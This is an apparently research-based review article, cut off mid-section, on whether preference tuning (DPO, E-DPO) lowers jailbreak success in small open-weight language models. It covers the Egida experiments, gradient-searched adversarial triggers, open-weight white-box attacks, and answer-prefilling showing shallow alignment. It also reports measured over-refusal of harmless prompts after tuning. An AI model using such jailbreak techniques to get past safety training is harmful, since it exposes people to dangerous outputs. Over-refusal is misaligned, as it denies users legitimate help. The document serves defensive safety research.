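# Does preference-based safety tuning make small open-weight language models harder to jailbreak? How it is measured and what the measurements show

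## Preference tuning, jailbreaks and the before-and-after test

A small language model is a text-generating neural network with fewer than about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (or weights) that training sets. Models of this size can run on a laptop or phone without a server connection. Many are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights so anyone can download, run and change the model. Most chat versions have also had some training to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that this training should have made the model refuse.

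Small models often give harmful answers despite refusal training. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attack methods on 59 small models from 15 families. The attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average against 36 of the models. Even without any attack, 22 of the models gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful questions.

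Preference tuning, a common defence against jailbreaks, trains a model further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. If the safe answer to a harmful request is always marked as better, the model should become more likely to give safe answers. Developers who do this often report that jailbreaks succeed less often afterwards. The strength of this evidence depends on what the pairs contained, which attacks the developers ran and what they counted as a success.

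### From raw text to a chat model

Index-1.9B, a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, was trained in the usual stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Pretraining used 2.8 trillion tokens and took about 28 days on 128 accelerator chips, according to *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

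The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Bilibili used fewer than 100,000 examples, picked from a pool of more than ten million. It then did preference tuning, with one pass over somewhat more than 100,000 preference pairs aimed at writing, instruction following and safety.

Other small models follow the same order with different amounts of data. *Instella* (2025) reports using 2.3 million instruction–response pairs for SFT alone on Instella-3B, a fully open 3-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 family from the research institute Ai2, went through SFT on 866,138 prompts, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Because the chat model that people download has also been through reinforcement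 learning, a clean comparison needs the checkpoints (saved states of the model) from just before and just after the preference stage.

A model can learn to refuse during SFT, preference tuning or both. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) post-trained 1-billion-parameter models with Tülu 3, the open recipe that OLMo 2 also follows. In Tülu 3, the SFT data includes three public collections of harmful and adversarial prompts with suitable answers, while the preference stage uses a general mix. OLMo 3, whose smallest model has 7 billion parameters, has safety data in both stages. Its data table, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, lists 10,957 SFT examples and 2,203 preference pairs from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. Those pairs make up about 1.5% of the roughly 150,000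 pairs in the preference set.

Meta also used both stages for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes mixing adversarial prompts with "borderline" ones, which resemble harmful requests but deserve a helpful answer. It reports that the 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher share of safety data in SFT than the 70-billion-parameter ones to reach comparable safety. Both sizes are larger than what this report calls small, so concluding that a 1-billion-parameter model needs a higher share still would be an extrapolation.

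### What a safety pair looks like

A single training record for safety preference tuning has three parts. This one is invented:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How can I read my flatmate's private messages without them noticing? |
| Chosen answer | I can't help with reading someone's messages without their consent. If something is worrying you, it may be better to raise it with them directly. |
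| Rejected answer | (An answer that agrees and begins to list steps.) |

The rejected answer is usually easy to get, because the model under training will often produce one, but the chosen answer takes more thought. Li and colleagues compared refusals written by people with refusals from the SFT model itself, produced under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation) that told it to refuse. They adopted the model's own refusals. The human-written ones had high perplexity, meaning that the SFT model assigned their wording very low probability, and training the model towards them raised the refusal rate and made it forget other abilities. This account is plausible but rests on the developers' word, because their published before-and-after scores cover instruction following, knowledge, open questions, writing and mathematics, but not safety.

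*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, uses much the same procedure. The model samples three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, and a system instruction forces one refusal. The benign prompts allow for pairs in which a needless refusal is the worse answer.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, went the other way on the chosen side. They kept the target model's own unsafe answer as the rejected one and took the safe answer from two unrelated models. If Li and colleagues are right about wording, that choice could matter for how much a tuned model over-refuses. (The models that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tuned had 7 billion parameters or more.)

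### The DPO loss

The commonest way to train on such pairs in open models is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For one pair, training lowers this loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\log \pi(\text{chosen}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})) - (\log \pi(\text{rejected}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected}))\big]\Big)$$

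- $\pi(\text{chosen})$ and $\pi(\text{rejected})$ are the probabilities that the model under training gives to each whole answer, given the prompt. The log of an answer's probability is the sum of the logs for its tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the same probabilities under a reference model, a frozen copy that does not change during training. This is normally the SFT model, which is also where $\pi$ starts.
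- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, so differences come in nats. A rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

The first round bracket measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The difference between the two, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin, and the loss is small when the margin is large. The full objective averages this loss over all pairs.

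This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, as Li and colleagues did. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both brackets are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 nats (making it about 7 times as probable) and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3 (making it about a twentieth as probable), the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is now about 0.47.

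With $\beta = 0.5$, the same movement would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of about 0.08. A model trained with a higher $\beta$ therefore needs to move less from the reference to reach the same loss.

The gradient (the direction in which each step changes the weights) raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The $\sigma$ term is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 in the example, and it approaches zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already orders correctly soon contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. The loss depends only on the margin, so two models can have the same loss even if one gives the refusal a lower probability than the other does.

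DPO replaced a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps: SFT, then a separate reward model that learns from human comparisons to score answers, then a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, that trains the language model to earn high scores. The last step usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues used the known form of the best possible model under this penalised objective. Its probability for an answer is the reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rearranging this equation gives a reward of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt.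 The standard model of human comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels, leaving the loss above. Developers no longer need a reward model or fresh samples from the language model during training, which largely explains why groups with little computing power use DPO. The original experiments covered sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they provide no evidence about jailbreaks.

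### The same loss, two kinds of pair

Nothing in the DPO formula mentions safety. What the model learns depends on the pairs, and developers use two quite different kinds.

In preference tuning for general helpfulness, the better answer is the one a rater likes more. For OLMo 2, 20 models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o, a larger commercial model from OpenAI, rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not for safety. The developers used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and drew the rejected one from the rest. If a harmful request is in such a dataset, a detailed, compliant answer could well score higher than a refusal on at least two of the four criteria.

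In safety preference tuning, the safe answer to a harmful request is defined as the better one. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept only the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from the model they were about to tune, so every record pairs an unsafe answer from that model with a safe alternative.

A developer's stated aim does not reliably show which kind of preference tuning took place. *Instella* describes the DPO stage as making the model's outputs "helpful, accurate, and safe", but the pairs come from the OLMo 2 preference mix for the 7-billion-parameter model, which uses the four ratings just described. Many other sets mix general and safety pairs. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, describes a mixture of 478,000 pairs that combines general sets with the one that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built, a second public set of harmful questions and a third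 that reflects Portuguese culture. If jailbreak success changes after training on such a mixture, the cause could be the safety pairs, the general pairs or an interaction between them.

Claiming that DPO makes models safer or less safe is incomplete without specifying the preference pairs used in training. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from leaving that out.

### What gets counted

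A direct request asks for something harmful plainly, with no attempt to get around a refusal. A jailbreak puts the same request in a form meant to avoid the refusal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge labels harmful. The judge may be a rule, a classifier or another language model. Published definitions vary slightly. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues count unsafe answers as a share of all answers and average over attacks, which matches the definition above when each request gets one attempt per attack, but not when it gets several.

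The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. Over-refusal means declining harmless prompts, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* tracks it as the "false refusal rate" alongside the rate of answers that break a safety policy. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused a benign request from XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. This one example shows that over-refusal occurs in models this small, but not how common it is.

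These numbers need not move together. The counts below are invented.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 direct requests: refusals | 60 | 95 |
| 100 direct requests: harmful answers | 35 | 3 |
| 100 direct requests: neither | 5 | 2 |
| 100 jailbreak prompts: refusals | 30 | 40 |
| 100 jailbreak prompts: harmful answers | 45 | 50 |
| 100 jailbreak prompts: neither | 25 | 10 |
| 100 harmless prompts: refusals | 4 | 15 |

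The tuning cut harmful answers to direct requests from 35 to 3, but over-refusal nearly quadrupled. On jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from 30% to 40%, and the ASR also rose, from 45% to 50%. Both can rise because the "neither" row shrank. That row matters more for small models than for large ones, since Wang and colleagues observe that small models often produce repetitive or garbled text under attack. If a model becomes more fluent, fewer attacks fail this way.

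Pooling the two harmful sets gives an ASR of 40% before tuning (80 harmful answers in 200) and 26.5% after (53 in 200). If every non-refusal is counted as a success, jailbreak success falls from 70% to 60%. Both calculations use accurate counts. Chang and colleagues use a non-refusal rate, but they first drop answers that fail a check for repetition and for echoing the prompt, which removes part of the problem.

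### Who can do what to the model

Attacks also differ in the access they need, which Wang and colleagues divide into three levels. With black-box access, the attacker sends text through an interface and sees only the text that comes back. Grey-box access adds the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. White-box access includes the model's architecture and weights, and therefore its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the chance of a given answer. An algorithm can use these gradients to search for an input that works, whereas a black-box attacker has to guess inputs and observe the replies.

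Anyone who downloads an open-weight model isn't limited to one of these levels, because they run the model on their own machine and can compute the gradients with ordinary machine-learning software. Wang and colleagues include the training data in their definition of white-box access, and many developers don't publish it, but computing a gradient takes only the weights and the input. The same person can remove the system prompt, write the opening words of the model's answer or train the model further. No company is in between to filter requests or notice a pattern of misuse, as Wang and colleagues point out about models that run offline. The level of access in a published test of an open-weight model is therefore the tester's choice. A test that uses only black-box attacks covers people who use the model inside someone else's app, but not people who have downloaded the weights.

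### The question

Fix a set of harmful requests, an attack with its budget of attempts, and a judge. Take two checkpoints of one small model that differ only in the preference tuning, and compute

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{after}) - \text{ASR}(\text{before}).$$

The question is whether $\Delta$ is negative, how large it is, and how far the answer depends on what was fixed.

"Before" has two common meanings. In the OLMo 2 pipeline, it is the SFT checkpoint, so $\Delta$ measures the effect of adding a preference stage. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started from finished chat models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained with DPO, so their $\Delta$ measures the effect of a second, safety-specific round. Results for one effect may not apply to the other.

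The models in a before-and-after test should differ only in the tuning, because pretraining also affects which jailbreaks work. Chang and colleagues did three pretraining runs with different random seeds on each of 25 datasets, then made two models from each run with identical safety training, for a total of 150 models of 1 billion parameters. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The correlation in which prompts worked was 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run on the same data in only 27% of pairs. Comparing a tuned model from one family with an untuned model from another therefore mixes the effect of tuning with differences from pretraining.

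A drop of a few points in jailbreak success between one checkpoint before preference tuning and one after may be luck, even if both descend from the same model. The safety-training seed, which changed only the order of the examples, accounted for about 19% of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks succeeded (95% interval 11% to 37%). That seed covered both SFT and DPO, so rerunning DPO alone from one SFT checkpoint would probably produce less variation.

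Researchers give four main answers to the question.

- Jailbreak success falls, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that it does so cheaply and even for kinds of attack absent from the training pairs.
- Only surface refusal improves, a view for which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue from the gradient of the DPO loss itself.
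- Ordinary preference tuning makes jailbreak success rise, as Wang and colleagues suggest from comparing small models that stopped at SFT with counterparts that went on to DPO.
- Prompt tests are the wrong test for open weights, because a person who holds the weights can train the refusals away and has no need of a clever prompt.

The reported fall comes from safety pairs, while the reported rise comes from whatever kind of DPO stages the developers used, so both can be true of the same model at different points in its training.

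## The case that safety preference tuning lowers attack success

Supporters of safety preference tuning say that the refusals a model learns carry over to topics and jailbreak styles missing from the training pairs, and that the tuning costs only a few dollars. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center built a dataset called Egida to test both claims, and their experiment is the best evidence for this view.

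### Keeping training and test attacks apart

The group collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, checked them by hand and sorted them into 27 topics. It then put each request into 20 attack styles. Eighteen of these came from earlier papers. For the other two, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the request, either in the past tense or as an instruction to write a technical report. Together with the plain requests, these made 61,830 prompts.

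Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained on 11 styles and tested on the other nine, and they split the topics in the same way. Violent crime, cybercrime and hate speech, for example, were used in training, while illegal weapons and drugs, non-violent crime and health appeared only in the test. The test set also included the two styles that had drawn the most unsafe answers from the untuned models, so the split didn't inflate the result. The training and test styles do overlap slightly, because two training styles and one test style are variants of a single published attack method. However, seven of the other eight test styles come from a method that isn't in the training set.

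The group tuned four finished chat models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. All four exceed the 5-billion-parameter limit for a small model. The group paired each model's own unsafe answers with safe ones, which gave 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model. The safe answers came from Mistral 7B or Phi-3 Small, which were given only the plain request, and the group reused each answer for every disguised version of that request. Training on these pairs therefore pushes a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one, which would help explain any effect on disguises that were not in its training data.

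### A fall of 10 to 30 points

After training on the full set, ASR on the unseen topics and styles fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Most of the drop came from the first 2,000 pairs, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept improving roughly in line with the amount of data.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks, but two left little room for improvement. On one of those two, every model had an ASR below 10% before tuning. The result therefore depends mainly on Egida's own test set and on ALERT, a second set of harmful requests that the group put into the same nine test styles.

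ASR varied much more between the nine attack styles than between harmful topics, and the hardest style differed from model to model, even within one family. The abstract gives a success rate of about 5% for the most successful style after tuning, but that figure can't apply equally to every model, given how much the families differed.

The group also retrained the models on subsets of the data, with between one and 12 attack styles or between one and six topics. Adding styles lowered ASR in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs mattered more. This supports the view that tuning generalises. If a model were only learning to recognise templates, it should need to see many of them, and a model trained on one style should do clearly worse on the rest.

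Model family mattered more than size. The larger untuned models were safer than the smaller ones, but after tuning on 1,000 preference pairs, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nine times its size. The researchers found no cause in the developers' technical reports, since both families were pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens and had already been through DPO. A developer with a small model from a third family can't predict from these results which of the two it will resemble.

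The cost claim is well supported. Training took between 8 minutes and 1.6 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and up to about 10 hours for the large ones. At cloud prices, the longest runs would cost about $3 for the smaller models and $20 for the large ones. Testing the models would cost far more than tuning them, because the 270 training runs used about 45 hours in total, while the 1,048 safety evaluations used 1,029 hours.

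### Over-refusal and the judge

A model can lower its ASR by refusing everything, so Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also ran OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. With Egida's own pairs, refusal rates on these prompts stayed roughly level for three of the four models, but Llama 3.1 70B's rate began to rise after about 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000.

The group then added data from other sources to test much larger training sets. At 50,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of its hard subset. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate stayed level even at 100,000 pairs. The Llama family became safer fastest but also started refusing harmless prompts, which suggests that some of its advantage is a general readiness to refuse. Still, over-refusal had barely changed at 2,000 pairs, when most of the safety gain had already appeared.

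These refusal rates come from keyword matching, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" and then helps anyway counts as a refusal. A larger gap is that OR-Bench consists of ordinary-looking questions, and the group did not test harmless requests written in the attack styles, such as an innocent question inside a role-play. A model that had learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak template would do well on both Egida's test and OR-Bench, but it would also refuse harmless role-play requests from people writing fiction.

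DPO had a larger drawback in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which compares it with methods that steer a model's internal activations as it generates text. DPO gave the lowest ASR under both fixed attacks tested, but the tuned models also refused about 28% of harmless prompts on average.

The safety labels came from Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta. To check the classifier, five members of the Barcelona group labelled answers from 10 models to 1,000 Egida requests, with three people labelling each answer. Excluding cases that a person marked as uncertain, the classifier agreed with the human raters 77.67% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 75.48% of the time. This suggests that using another person instead of the classifier would not have made the labels more consistent.

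A different judge would have changed the level of the scores. Each rater labelled 600 answers, and the number they called unsafe ranged from 175 (29%) to 243 (41%). That spread is as wide as the smallest improvement in the study. Using one judge before and after tuning keeps the threshold fixed, so the fall in attack success rate is more trustworthy than the absolute figures. However, the judge, Llama Guard, also screened the chosen answers in the training pairs, so the models may have partly learned to produce answers that it classifies as safe.

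### Attacks that search for a weakness

Each of Egida's attacks is a fixed template or a single rewrite that doesn't adapt to the model's responses, whereas a person whose first attempt fails can try something else. The results on the nine held-out styles partly address this limitation, because a model that had only memorised the training templates should have been as easy to break with new ones as it was before tuning. But the held-out styles are also public templates, so they are a much weaker test than an attacker who adapts.

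Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested 13 open models against adaptive attacks. A trigger is a string of tokens, usually nonsense, that an attacker adds to a harmful request. The search for a trigger requires white-box access and swaps tokens until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The researchers ran each search for up to 24 hours and measured how much the trigger raised ASR above the rate for the request alone, counting any decrease as zero.

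Six of the models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were safety-trained with RLHF or DPO. The other seven were trained only on example answers. On average, triggers built on models in this second group barely raised ASR on any of the six preference-tuned models. The six include Gemma 2B, the only model in the main set with under 5 billion parameters.

Triggers built directly on the preference-tuned model often failed too. On Llama 2 13B, three such triggers raised ASR by an average of only 4 points. After 100 search steps, triggers had not raised ASR at all on Llama 2 7B or one of the Starling models, but they had raised it by at least 40 points on models with only supervised safety training.

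Meade and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B base model to imitate the answers of the preference-tuned Llama 2 7B chat model. The resulting model gave fewer unsafe answers to plain harmful requests than one of the Starling models, but triggers still jailbroke it within the first few steps. So a model can closely copy another's refusals without gaining much of its resistance to attack.

The study also undercut an earlier belief that a trigger found on one model will usually work on others, because triggers failed to transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Testing a new model with an old trigger copied from another model therefore gives little evidence of how it would fare against a trigger made for it.

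The models differ in too many other ways for these results to prove that preference tuning provides the resistance. For several of the preference-tuned models, developers also had people look for weaknesses and trained against what they found. OpenChat 3.5 7B also resisted transferred triggers, although it had no preference-based safety training. Other adaptive attacks work differently and might succeed where a 24-hour search finds nothing.

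Meade and colleagues ran one controlled comparison, training Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B twice on the same public collection of human preferences, once with SFT and once with DPO. Triggers raised attack success as quickly on the DPO version as on the SFT version, and by about as much. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work properly. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and no other pair of models in the study differed only in training method.

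### Results below 5 billion parameters

The trigger result leaves it unclear whether safety preference tuning makes small models harder to jailbreak. Egida can't answer that question because its smallest model has 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues' survey of 59 small models shows how vulnerable they are, but it doesn't test the effect of tuning on safety preference pairs.

The closest small-scale counterpart to Egida is an experiment by Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They built a benchmark of 43,961 jailbreak prompts that use four attack strategies to elicit hate speech about 16 minority groups. In their preference pairs, the rejected responses were the model's own harmful answers and the chosen responses were refusals from Google's Gemini. They trained the model twice, leaving something different out each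 time.

When all prompts about Native Americans were left out of training, tuning lowered ASR on those prompts from 68% to 27%. When the attack strategy of presenting a hateful claim as an exercise in logic was left out, ASR on that strategy fell from 94% to 61%. That is still high, but the untuned model had been weakest against this strategy. A 33-point drop on an unseen strategy in a model this small is evidence against the idea that only large models can generalise from safety pairs.

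The experiment was easier than Egida's in one respect, because it tested unseen groups and unseen attack strategies separately, whereas Egida's test prompts combined new topics with new styles. It also had no harmless prompts to check for over-refusal, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting* has no comparison models trained on the same safe answers with SFT, so training on those answers could have lowered ASR even without a preference loss. *Post-Training Alignment Against Prompt Injection* (Sawant, Bartakke and colleagues, 2025), a university course report that has not been peer reviewed, includes the missing comparisons for two slightly larger models. It covers SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. All figures below are percentages of 620 harmful prompts, and "neither" means an evasive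 or nonsensical answer.

| | Untuned | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base model: harmful answers | 39.5 | 42.4 | 39.2 | 29.7 |
| Refusals | 6.6 | 31.9 | 12.1 | 36.5 |
| Neither | 53.9 | 25.6 | 48.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, chat model: harmful answers | 9.0 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Refusals | 25.6 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 75.8 |
| Neither | 65.3 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 21.5 |

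DPO alone made almost no difference to ASR on either model. DPO after SFT gave the lowest ASR on both. On the Llama model, though, much of the improvement over SFT came from evasive or nonsensical answers rather than refusals. Harmful answers fell by 12.7 points, while refusals rose by only 4.6 points.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers besides the lack of review. Most of the test prompts (520 of the 620) came from AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful instructions, so the table mainly covers direct requests. The judge rated only 37.4% of the untuned Qwen model's answers to ordinary instructions as helpful, which is oddly low for a finished chat model and suggests something was wrong with the prompts or the judging. The arm with both stages used half the training examples for SFT and the other half for DPO, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from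 that of the data.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) also reports that DPO failed on its own, in three attempts on a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model that had not yet had any supervised safety training. At least one attempt used answers that the model itself had generated. None of the three changed the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests, although the training statistics can look perfect in such a case. The developers attribute the failures to the strength of that existing tendency and a small dataset.

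The DPO loss makes this outcome possible because it rewards change relative to the reference model. Suppose a model refuses a request one time in a million, and training makes the refusal about 3,000 times likelier (a gain of 8 nats). The margin will look large, but the model will still refuse only 0.3% of the time. SFT on refusals first would make the refusal common enough for a gain of that size to show up in the answers. Egida's models had all had safety training already, and so had the Llama model that Brito and colleagues used, if it was the standard chat version. Safety pairs therefore probably work best on a model that already refuses fairly often, and poorly on a small base model fresh from pretraining.

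### Changing the reference model

An earlier experiment suggests another way to get more safety from DPO. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) trained a public SFT checkpoint of a Mistral model with standard DPO and with a modified version called E-DPO. The model has 7 billion parameters, which is above the small range. They used a public preference dataset that mixed harmful and ordinary prompts.

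One criticism of standard DPO is that it keeps the model close to its reference model, the SFT checkpoint, which may be quite willing to comply with harmful prompts. This preserves some of the behaviour that the tuning is supposed to remove.

E-DPO changes what the reference model reads. For each harmful prompt $x$, the reference gets $x_s$, the same prompt with a short instruction in front that asks for an ethical answer. The model under training still gets $x$ alone. The loss becomes

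$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\log \pi(\text{chosen}\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen}\mid x_s)) - (\log \pi(\text{rejected}\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected}\mid x_s))\big]\Big).$$

Ordinary prompts stay unchanged. The model thus learns to respond much as the SFT checkpoint would have under a safety instruction, and it no longer needs that instruction at inference time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the extra instruction raises the reference model's log-probability of the safe answer by 2 nats and lowers that of the harmful answer by 3 nats. The margin for a pair that prefers the safe answer starts at zero in standard DPO, but at $0.1 \times (-2 - 3) = -0.5$ in E-DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. The pair's loss is then about 0.97 instead of 0.69, and its weight in the gradient is 0.62 instead of 0.5, so it changes the model more.

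If the rater preferred the harmful answer, the pair instead starts with a margin of $+0.5$ and a weight of only 0.38. So E-DPO gives more weight to pairs in which the rater preferred the safe answer and less to those in which the rater preferred the harmful one, without relabeling the data. This matters most for general preference data, where raters may often have preferred the harmful answer.

Su and colleagues tested the three models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using direct requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. Average ASR was 44.47% for the SFT checkpoint, 42.00% after standard DPO and 36.95% after E-DPO. On 100 requests from AdvBench, with the same attacks, the averages were 40.09%, 28.40% and 20.89%.

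Standard DPO lowered the average ASR on HarmBench by only 2.5 points, and its effect varied by attack. ASR on direct requests fell from 32.25% to 27.50%, but it rose for five of the ten jailbreaks, including the human-written ones (from 35.50% to 37.15%). Such a small and inconsistent change is weak evidence that standard DPO on mixed data helps at all. E-DPO had a lower ASR than the SFT checkpoint on nine of the ten jailbreaks and a 0.25-point higher ASR on the tenth.

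E-DPO made the model only slightly less useful than DPO did. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation on a scale up to 10, the SFT checkpoint got 6.3, the DPO model 6.8 and the E-DPO model 6.6. Su and colleagues also found that adding the safety instruction to every prompt in the dataset made the model less safe than adding it only to the harmful ones. A developer who wants to use the method therefore needs a reasonably good way to find the harmful prompts first.

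### Developers' own scores, stage by stage

If preference tuning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, the effect should appear in the scores developers publish for each training stage. Ai2 publishes such scores for some of its models, though the safety measures differ between reports. *OLMo* (2024) gives scores on ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text about minority groups. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives accuracy on XSTest, where a model loses points for refusing harmless prompts as well as for answering harmful ones. *Tulu 3* (2024) includes a score for resisting Do Anything Now prompts, a family of role-play jailbreaks.

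| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | ToxiGen (lower is better) | 14.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | XSTest (higher is better) | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | XSTest (higher is better) | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Do Anything Now (higher is safer) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Do Anything Now (higher is safer) | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |

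All of these models are above the small size range. The largest improvement is in toxicity, which isn't a jailbreak measure, and SFT had already produced most of the drop from 81.4. XSTest scores hardly change. In the only rows that involve jailbreaks, resistance fell during DPO, by 18.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model and by 24.7 in the larger one.

The headline results don't show this. *Tulu 3* reports a safety average for its 8-billion-parameter model of 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end of training, against 75.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model. The comparison with Meta's model is favorable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO stage. Developers also don't always choose their DPO settings with safety in mind. When Ai2 compared DPO learning rates for OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* plotted an average score that excluded safety.

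An outside test of OLMo 3 points the same way. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran harmful prompts from two public benchmarks on the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and SFT lowered the rate to 3.0% in the Instruct branch. DPO then raised it, and reinforcement learning lowered it again, but only to 3.9%. On AILuminate, the other benchmark, the rate was 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% in the final model. The branch that Ai2 trained for long reasoning also became less safe during DPO.

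These setbacks don't contradict Egida, because Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were tuned mostly on general preference pairs. In Egida, tuning made Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to every held-out attack style, including Do Anything Now.

Egida's result is harder to get in a normal training pipeline, because many developers mix safety pairs with general preference data so that one preference stage can serve several aims. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested mixtures at several proportions. Every mixture produced a less safe model than safety pairs alone, and they advise against mixing. A developer who wants the fall in attack success that they measured would probably have to train on the safety pairs in a separate final round, then check the model's other abilities again.

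## The case that tuning teaches surface refusal

Critics of current safety training think that tuning mainly changes how a model begins its answer to a recognisably harmful request. In their view, once a harmful answer has begun, the model is about as likely to continue it as it was before tuning. If they are right, ASR would fall in tests where the model writes its own opening, as in Egida, but stay high wherever an attacker can get past the opening.

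A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose tuning cuts the chance of a compliant opening from 60% to 1%, while the chance of harmful text after such an opening stays at 90%. The chance of a harmful answer falls from 54% to 0.9%, but an attacker who can supply the opening still succeeds 90% of the time.

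### How far into the answer the change reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They looked for it in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which are larger than the models this report counts as small.

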